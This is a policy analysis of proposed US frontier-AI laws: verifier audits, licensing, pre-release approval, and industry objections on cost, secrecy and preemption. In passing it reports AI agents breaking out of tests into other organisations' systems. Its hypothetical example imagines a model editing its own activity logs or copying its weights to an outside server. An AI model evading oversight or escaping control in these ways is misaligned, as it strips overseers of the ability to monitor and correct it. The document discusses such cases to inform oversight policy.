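The audit covers the safety framework, how the company is run, how it monitors risk and what it has done about the risks it found. It also covers models used only inside the company, which the White House's voluntary review would miss. In this example, the verifier finds that the filters on the public chatbot work well, but that the company's own research agents run on an unfiltered version and nobody reads their logs. The verifier recommends that the company restrict the agents and review the logs.

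The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, on 1 March 2029. The developer has until 15 March to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days, until 22 March, to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By 31 March the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. The next report is due by 1 September.

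The verifier cannot wait until September to report that the situation has gotten worse. If it concludes that an earlier finding of adequate safeguards is no longer valid, it must send a supplemental report within a week. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. It may also refer violations of the assessment rules to the attorney general. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

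The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

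The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, officials could not have used export controls on those grounds to take Anthropic's models offline.

A developer faces a fine of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to answer a report, but the bill itself does not require the developer to make the changes that the verifier recommends. The Under Secretary's rules might require them. If they don't, Commerce could have a signed opinion that a company's safeguards were inadequate but no power to act on it until the danger was "present or impending" and it could issue an emergency order.

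The annual compliance audit for large developers is simpler and could start sooner, because the auditor needs no licence. The first would be due a year after the bill became law. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially followed its own framework, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company may make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The bill is unclear about who sees the full report. Officials receive a redacted copy under one clause, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the original.

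### What an auditor adds

The best argument for auditors is that, with a legal right to interview staff and read logs, they could find out whether a safeguard described in a framework exists. California's law gives officials no such right. Companies may also be more willing to show sensitive material to an auditor with a duty of confidentiality than to an agency whose files may be open to public records requests.

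Private firms can also build staff faster than the civil service because they can offer higher salaries and hire people in weeks. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, called federal third-party evaluation "a very good way to build capacity" quickly in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Lori Trahan's office. A verifier may also subcontract part of an assessment, for instance to a laboratory with expertise in pathogens, as long as it takes responsibility for the result.

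Auditors can also change their methods without waiting for Congress. King praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Licence applicants must propose their own tests and explain how they will keep them up to date, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate.

The licence also makes the verifier accountable. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the verifier loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or uses methods that technology has made obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if a model the verifier verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

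At least one developer, OpenAI, has endorsed a plan for mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Charlie Bullock, who had defended the legality of the 2024 reporting rule, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws in it.

### Illinois, Virginia and California

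Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028 and will probably be the first required by any American law on frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state does not license the auditors. The state would therefore have no licence to revoke if an auditor did bad work, though the auditor could still lose clients or its reputation.

Earlier versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system, but the enacted law instead requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how one might work. A bill in the New York State Senate would add outside verification to the RAISE Act. The bill defines a verifier as anyone the developer hires for the job except its own affiliates, which is a weak test of independence.

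California lawmakers proposed in December 2026 to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). A resident auditor could notice a safeguard being switched off, which a firm that visits twice a year would probably miss. But people who share an office tend to grow close, which can make an auditor less independent. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to a different power plant after at most seven years. Its inspectors also work for the government, not for a firm that the plant hired.

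### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. This arrangement can go wrong, as it has in financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect the auditors' work.

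The inspections did not solve the problem. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the board's inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, AI verifiers would start without the detailed rules and two decades of inspection that these accounting firms had.

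The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants. Some plants kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers had the emissions measured again and found that 59% did.

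For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, had some of the readings checked, and later paid auditors extra for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it shows that the usual arrangement can produce worthless reports and that a regulator can fix it.

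The July bill includes some of these remedies. For the annual audit, it forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. It lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the researchers had emissions measured again. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, which could include a ban on consulting.

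The bill does not include random assignment or a central pool. It could add both with little new administration, because large developers would already pay the Under Secretary a fee to cover the registry's costs. Commerce could collect a second fee, choose each developer's verifier and pay that verifier. Developers could then no longer replace a strict verifier with a lenient one. Supporters of competition among verifiers might object, but verifiers could still compete for licences on the quality of their methods.

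### Too few qualified assessors

The top tier would probably contain about five companies today. If three verifiers divided them up, one client would account for more than half of an average verifier's income from this work. The verifier would then find it hard to tell that client its safeguards were inadequate.

A small market also weakens the threat of revocation. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. In 2005, prosecutors pursuing one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters settled without a conviction, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three. An Under Secretary with two or three licensed verifiers would face the same problem, since revoking one licence might leave the largest developers with nobody to assess them.

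Revocation matters more because the bill removes most other penalties. A licensed verifier is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings but sets no fine, although general laws against lying to the government might apply. A reasonable argument for the immunity is that one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier, so few firms would enter the market without protection.

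Fast private hiring helps less than it first appears to. Higher salaries can attract people from developers and CAISI, but they don't quickly increase the number of people who know how to test a frontier model. Many of these people have worked for a developer and may still own its shares. The Under Secretary must also staff a new office and write the licensing rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes that office in a single line of its definitions.

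The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the first verifier with spare capacity receives a licence, but the bill sets no deadline for granting that licence. If the Under Secretary licensed no verifiers, the largest developers would face only the compliance audit.

### No agreed standard to certify against

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting rules. Under the July bill, a verifier has to decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

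Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the main danger is that it helps someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people. One verifier puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 expected deaths. American transport regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the expected harm is $13 billion. That is less than the benefits, and the model passes. Another verifier puts the chance at 1 in 100, which raises the expected harm to $130 billion, and the model fails. No test available today can settle a tenfold disagreement about an event that has never happened. The formula also allows a more profitable model to be more dangerous, which many people would not expect from a safety certificate.

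Supporters of the bill see some variety among verifiers as useful. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said in a statement collected by Lori Trahan's office that verifiers make oversight "adaptive in a way static rules never could". Different verifiers may find different problems, and weaker methods can be dropped with experience. But competition among verifiers improves quality only if developers want quality, and a developer that needs a passing report may prefer the verifier with the easiest tests.

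Evidence about which verifiers are reliable will also accumulate slowly. Accounting failures happen every year, so investors and regulators can learn which auditors missed them. But a verifier that overlooks a catastrophic risk may look exactly like a good one until the catastrophe happens. Commerce would need to learn from smaller failures, such as a model escaping from a test environment that the verifier had called secure, and from having a different verifier repeat some assessments.

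More than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told Senate leaders that audits must be compulsory and independent, and that the government should set binding safety standards, in a letter released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). One recipient was Thune, now the Senate majority leader, whose own bill would have had the Commerce Department write the standards.

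The July bill gives the Under Secretary part of that power, through rules on the minimum contents of frameworks and assessments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office calls this authority "narrow", but the rules could determine whether a certificate is meaningful. They could start with a short list of tests that every verifier must run, for example on help with pathogens, attacks on computer networks and escape from the developer's control. Verifiers could add their own tests. Officials could then compare results on the required tests across companies and see whether one verifier was consistently more generous than the others. Annual compliance audits could begin while Commerce was still writing the list, because checking whether a company follows its own framework doesn't require it.

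## The case for government approval before release

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model even if an auditor had reported that the company's safeguards were inadequate, unless officials had enough evidence of a looming catastrophe to suspend it. Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model is acceptable. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays unreleased.

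Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose such a requirement in the United States. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing, but a company could still release a model that failed every test.

### Why a warning may not be enough

The law usually deals with dangerous products by making manufacturers pay for the harm afterwards, which gives them a reason to be careful. But payment can't undo deaths, and the threat of it deters a manufacturer only up to the amount it can pay. American transport regulators value each death prevented at $13 million. At that rate, an epidemic that killed a million people would cause $13 trillion of harm, far more than any AI developer could pay. Developers therefore have too little financial reason to prevent the worst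 outcomes.

This argument is strongest for open models and for those that could help someone start an epidemic. It is weaker for a chatbot that gives bad advice and that the company can switch off the same day. Supporters could therefore propose requiring approval only for models that might cause irreversible harm.

Competition is another reason to require approval. Suppose two companies have finished similar models, and each would like three more months for testing. If only one waits, it loses customers, and the public still gets a poorly tested model from the other. Both companies might prefer a rule that makes them both wait.

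Many people in the industry seem to think that companies need government help to slow down safely. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for licences, but their request makes little sense if each company can safely slow down alone.

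Companies sometimes delay a model even when their rivals don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A six-week delay doesn't show that a company would wait six months while its rivals released new models.

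Supporters also argue that a report achieves little if nobody can act on it. In a letter to Senate leaders, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on 16 September, a coalition wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. Twenty organisations signed it, including Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The five individual signers include Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

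The letter also calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them, publicly or internally. It does not call for approval before release, so some signers may oppose licensing. A government could enforce a binding standard by fining companies after release. But if the standard exists because some harms are irreversible, it is hard to see why officials should have to wait until a failing model is on sale before they can act.

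### From the licensing proposals of 2023

The idea was fashionable three years earlier. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That summer, Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for both development and release. In September the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Hawley, published an outline for an independent body that would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models.

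The proposals made little progress in Congress, and the federal government later opposed even state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Interest returned in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

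In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said that only legislation could make every company accept them.

### Compulsory tests that nobody can fail

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and every developer of such a model would have to take part. On request, a developer would hand over its code, training data, model weights and details of how it trained the model. Anyone who released a model without complying would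 pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before going on sale, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. The bill bans release only if the developer does not take part in the programme or does not supply what the department asks for. A developer that met both requirements would get a formal report on the risks and could then release the model, however bad the report was.

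The department would have no power to reject a dangerous model, but the bill could still delay releases. It sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define when a developer has finished taking part. If the department kept asking for more material, the developer would be out of compliance until it answered, and the bill gives developers no specific right of appeal. The department could therefore hold up a safe model for months without intending to.

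The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the company, so it doesn't forbid in-house use. But a developer must take part once it takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore demand and test a model that the company never planned to sell, although it could not stop the company from using it in-house.

The bill is best understood as a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The programme would also study whether AI might reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from a research institute that fears superintelligence could destroy civilisation, praises the senators for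 taking the possibility of superintelligence seriously.

It makes sense to test models before setting a standard, but the bill's definitions would need work before they could serve as one. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answered in English after its operator told it to use French would qualify. A definition this broad does little harm in a research programme, but nearly every model would fail a licensing test based on it.

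### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released their SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The table compares both with the older Hawley-Blumenthal bill, using Hashim and colleagues' account of the two newer ones.

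| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Standard | None | Evaluation rules from a new Commerce Department regulator | Binding government safety standards |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody, once the developer has complied | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
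| In-house use | Developer must take part in testing but may use the model | Approval applies to release | Testing comes before in-house use |

The two newer bills differ most in who evaluates the model. Under the MONITOR Act, officials decide whether to approve release based on a private verifier's findings. This lets the government start with a smaller staff, but officials may struggle to notice a weak evaluation. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the decision could also be affected by the same conflicts of interest found in financial auditing. The SAFE AI Act avoids that conflict by using government evaluators, but the government then has to recruit people who could earn much more at the companies they are evaluating.

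The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that tries to control how quickly AI improves. CAISI could require a company to set and follow limits on the growth of its models' capabilities or on the resources that go into them. It could also require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated research.

Limits on resources are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. If a company commits to using no more than three times as much training compute for each new model as for the last, an evaluator can check the plan before training starts. But if it commits to models whose skill at a set of research tasks no more than doubles in a year, it learns the result only after training. It can then only restrict or delete a model whose skill has tripled. A compute limit can miss progress from better training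 methods, however, so regulators might need both kinds of limit.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's network without anyone asking it to, the hospital could sue the developer. Liability would deal mainly with harms that a developer can afford to pay for, while the testing and blocking powers are meant for harms too large for it to cover.

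The time allowed for a decision could matter as much as the standard for approval. Neither Hashim and colleagues' account of the two bills nor the SAFE sponsors' announcement gives a deadline for reviewing a model. The announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "due process" without describing an appeal. Under general US administrative law, a company can usually ask a court to overturn an agency's final decision or to order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably. Either lawsuit could take longer than the model stays competitive, so an appeal would have to be fast to help a developer much.

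A bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block certain unsafe models, but developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would also require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In September the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests. Civil liberties groups worry that officials could refuse a model for political reasons, which a court can also check.

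### One model under both bills

Suppose either bill became law on 1 January 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months later, on 1 July 2028. A developer finishes training a model on 1 September 2028. It wants its own researchers to start using the model on 15 September and plans to sell it from 1 December. The test results and review lengths in this example are invented.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement does not stop the researchers from starting on 15 September. Meanwhile, an independent verification organisation tests the model for release. It finds that a persistent user can get past the filters and obtain usable instructions for making a virus more contagious. The government withholds approval until the company adds a second filter and the verifier repeats the test, then approves the model on 10 January 2029. The company has lost almost six weeks of sales, and the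 public never had access to the version with the weak filter.

But by then, the company's research agents have been using the model for almost four months. If one of them had copied the model's weights to an outside server in October, requiring approval before release would not have prevented it.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators have to test the model before 15 September. The weak filter may matter less at this stage, because only employees use the model. The evaluators care more about whether the model can escape its computing environment and whether people can see what it does. They find that it can edit its own activity logs. If the government's standards require logs that a model cannot change, the researchers have to wait until the company fixes the logs. CAISI could also require a person to approve each large experiment that the model proposes.

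The evaluators then test the public version, find the weak filter and tell the Commerce Secretary, who blocks the release until the company fixes the filter. The company may lose the same six weeks of sales, plus whatever time its researchers spent waiting in September.

The coalition letter cites recent incidents to argue for testing before both kinds of use, and those incidents support the SAFE approach better than approval for release alone. But in the OpenAI case, the agent escaped during a test. Under either bill, a test of hacking ability could itself be dangerous, so the rules would have to cover the security of the testing environment as well as the model's behaviour.

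The example also depends on when the company finishes the model. If it had finished in January 2028, most of the SAFE AI Act would not yet have applied. The Commerce Secretary could have issued an emergency order to halt the model, because that power would begin almost immediately, but there would have been no compulsory test to show that an order was needed.

Officials need time to write standards, and 18 months may be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Congress could shorten the delay by giving evaluators access to the companies immediately and making the standards binding later. The Hawley-Blumenthal programme could start within 90 days because nobody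 would have to agree on a standard first.

### What a model would have to pass

The lack of an agreed standard is the most serious objection to approval. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that testers can learn a lot from attacking a model but cannot tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. It argues that licensed private verifiers should therefore do the work instead of CAISI, because they could develop better tests. But private verifiers don't have those tests yet either. Much of the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on the access developers grant them.

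Uncertainty is a bigger problem for a licensing agency than for an auditor. An auditor can describe what it doesn't know and leave the decision to others, while the agency has to say yes or no. If the agency demands proof that a model is safe, it will never approve one, but if it approves any model in which it finds no problem, it could approve an unsafe model because the testing was careless.

Supporters can answer part of this by asking for less than proof of safety. Even if officials cannot say which test results are good enough, they could refuse a model that gives an amateur working instructions for a pathogen, or one that has just escaped from a secure test. They could also require precautions they know how to check, such as protection against theft and a tested way to shut the model down. Approval would then mean only that the model had passed these checks, and a dangerous model could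 still get through. An agency could deliver this, although many voters would expect more from a government licence.

### The cost of waiting

Delay does harm if a model would help doctors, scientists or people who defend computer networks. Suppose a new model would bring $20 billion of benefits a year beyond those of existing models. A one-month review would then cost about $1.7 billion. The review would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $13 trillion epidemic by more than about 1 in 8,000.

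Delaying the release of a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the epidemic would be justified if the review removed even a fifth of the risk. For a model with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the same review would waste money. The calculation supports requiring approval for a small class of dangerous models and counts against requiring it for every model above a compute threshold. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so officials would have to judge which models are dangerous enough to need approval.

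A month's review can also turn into a much longer wait. Suppose an agency has two teams and each review takes six weeks, so it finishes about 17 reviews a year. If developers submit 20 models a year, nearly three will be waiting at the end of the first year, and a new applicant will wait about eight weeks before its review begins. The delay will grow every year unless the agency hires more people.

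A legislature could set a deadline after which the developer may release the model even if the government has not reached a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal of this kind, in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. It concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. A deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also lets some models be released untested. It would be better to allow one extension if officials gave written reasons, and to fund the agency well enough that it seldom needed one. Officials could also let hospitals and network defenders use a model early, as the White House's voluntary scheme does, so that those with the most to gain would wait less.

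### Models from abroad

Refusing to approve a model in the United States does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one from another country. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". China requires public chatbots to complete a filing before launch, though President Trump wrote in September that it would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". The filing procedure mostly checks content, so a Chinese laboratory could still publish a model that an American regulator would have refused.

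The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would apply to foreign laboratories. It covers anyone who releases a large model for use in American foreign commerce, and it counts publishing open weights as a release. The developer would have to give the Energy Department its training data and weights on request. But a Chinese company would probably refuse, and the United States would have trouble collecting a fine.

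*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and they could also steal American algorithms and weights. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

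This is a better argument for limits on development than for approval before release. Withholding approval would slow distillation, because a foreign company can't distil a model it can't use. But the weights would remain on the developer's servers during the review, and thieves could still take them. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would leave less to steal, but they would do more harm to American research.

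Even if foreign companies catch up, requiring approval can gain time. If a comparable foreign model would appear eight months later, refusing to approve an American one gives defenders eight months to repair software or prepare for a disease. If the gap were only three weeks, refusal would achieve little, and the main effect would be that the American company lost its customers. An agency would therefore need to track foreign models and reconsider a refusal when an equivalent became available.

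### Whether licensing would protect the largest companies

OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 made some people suspect that the leading companies wanted to shut out competitors. The direct cost of a review would probably do little to shut them out. At $2 per chip-hour, the model in the earlier example, just above 10^26 operations, would cost about $134 million to train, so a $5 million review would add less than 4%. Delay would hurt a start-up more than an established company, because the start-up may have no older models to bring in revenue while it waits.

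Large companies could also influence the content of the rules. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This suggests that a large company may prefer a weak government power over all developers, itself included, to strict licensing that keeps rivals out, and that Congress should worry at least as much about companies weakening the tests as about companies using them against competitors.

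An agency could reduce both dangers by publishing the general criteria for its tests, charging fees in proportion to revenue and giving a company's first model priority over another company's minor update. It would also need its own experts, because officials who rely on the largest developers to explain the science will tend to write standards that those developers already meet.

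## Industry objections on cost, secrecy and conflicting laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both support mandatory requirements for frontier developers, and each has published a plan for them. They object mainly to differing state laws and to giving officials too much discretion over releases. Start-ups and their investors fear the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that publish open models fear rules that assume a developer can switch a model off. Trade associations represent many firms that will never train a frontier model but must follow other state AI laws.

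### The cost of compliance

The largest figure in the dispute comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

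Federal taxes come to about 17% of the economy's output, so $561 billion in revenue requires about $3.3 trillion of extra output. State AI laws would therefore have to be holding back nearly 1% of the country's likely output over those ten years. Laws on hiring software or consumer chatbots might slow AI adoption by ordinary businesses, but SB 53 is unlikely to, since a bank that uses a chatbot has no duties under it. The estimate is therefore almost no guide to what frontier reporting costs.

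There seems to be no comparable estimate for the frontier laws alone. BIS expected its quarterly reports to take each company a few hundred hours a year, and the state laws require more. If a developer needed ten full-time employees to write its framework and reports, at $500,000 each, it would spend $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the full state duties begin, and 0.02% for a company with revenue of $25 billion.

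Investors say that such fixed costs favour the largest companies. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the law took some account of start-ups. But he warned that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze start-ups out. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws would divert money that developers, especially small ones, could better spend on safety.

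Most start-ups build products on another company's model, so the frontier laws don't apply to them. A company that trains its own frontier model has probably spent over $100 million on computing power. The cost objection is more convincing for a company about to cross the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology compares audits and pre-release tests at that point to a "tollbooth", and argues that their effect on newcomers depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. The cost objection is weak against basic reports, stronger against audits and strongest against approval, which can also delay a start-up's only product.

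An approval rule would burden developers of open models much more than incident reporting would. Incident reporting requires little of these developers because they can't see what people do with downloaded weights, which the Institute for Security and Technology treats as a gap in coverage. Under an approval rule, they would have to satisfy the regulator about every later use at once. *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC* (Bolt, 2026) describes an August appeal by leading American firms for a free and competitive AI market, which they said would encourage innovation and counter China.

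### Trade secrets and security details

In comments to the White House in March 2025, Google asked the government to oppose compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards.

A confidential filing can also leak. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that held security plans and vulnerability assessments the government had required chemical plants to submit. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but it had to warn the plants that the hackers might have done so. A collection of reports on how each AI company guards its model weights would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

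Governments can reduce this danger by collecting less information. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give an agency the details only on request. Officials could also read the most sensitive documents at the company instead of storing copies.

Redaction protects companies too, but they could use it to hide information that belongs in a report. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would let developers redact reports to protect "security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". The Institute for Security and Technology objects that a company would both write the report and decide what to leave out. The annual audit in OpenAI's plan would not catch an improper redaction, because the auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, not whether its public report was complete.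 The institute recommends a list of what reports must contain, an unredacted copy for the regulator and someone to settle disputes over redactions.

Anthropic's plan partly addresses this. An outside evaluator would read the full report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator could not reveal confidential details such as the model's size or architecture, but could otherwise publish its concerns.

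The secrecy objection is weak against the state transparency reports, which describe how a company tests its model but contain little that a competitor could use. It is stronger against a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's, because the Energy Department could demand a model's weights and training data, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model.

### The same facts for several governments

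If a developer's model were stolen and shut down a hospital, the developer might have to report to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would add a report to CAISI. Working out whether the event counts under each law takes much longer than copying the same facts into another form, because the definitions differ, and the company must do it while still dealing with the incident.

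This objection applies to reporting more than the others do, but governments can address it without repealing any laws. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, though no such federal rule exists yet. States could also agree on one form and one set of definitions. Lehane himself argues that states can create a national standard in practice by passing matching laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that aligning the rules would take substantial work because existing American and European rules don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats.

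Duplicate audits would cost more than duplicate reports because each audit takes time from engineers and from the few qualified auditors. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for common standards so that several jurisdictions can accept one audit.

### Losing ground to China

Lehane also argues that a patchwork of laws would slow the United States in supplying AI to other democracies. No company seems to have shown that it lost a lead over a Chinese competitor because of a reporting duty, and a few weeks of paperwork a year is unlikely to have that effect. Requiring approval might if reviews took months, and limiting the growth of capabilities almost certainly would unless Chinese progress slowed as well.

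Unpredictable government action can also hurt American companies abroad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, claims that the restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. He doesn't measure the damage, and four months is a short time in which to conclude that it is permanent. But a foreign hospital that lost a model overnight would have a good reason to consider a Chinese open model, which nobody could switch off. That risk is an argument for a law with published criteria. OpenAI, whose own launch was also restricted in June, now asks for a consistent and repeatable federal process.

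### The case for one national rule

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the demand the industry most agrees on. Google asked for it in its 2025 comments, OpenAI includes it in its blueprint, and CCIA has campaigned for it in Congress while opposing individual state bills. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

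A developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If California required a change to the training, people in Texas would get the changed model too, though they have no vote in California. States also lack classified information about foreign weapons and hackers. Lehane argues that states should therefore leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

The patchwork of state laws is less of a problem for frontier developers than CCIA's count suggests. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, but only three states have passed the main frontier laws, and OpenAI's own blueprint says that these share common requirements. The industry's fear is about what states will do next, which is reasonable because lawmakers in New York and California have already proposed stronger outside checks.

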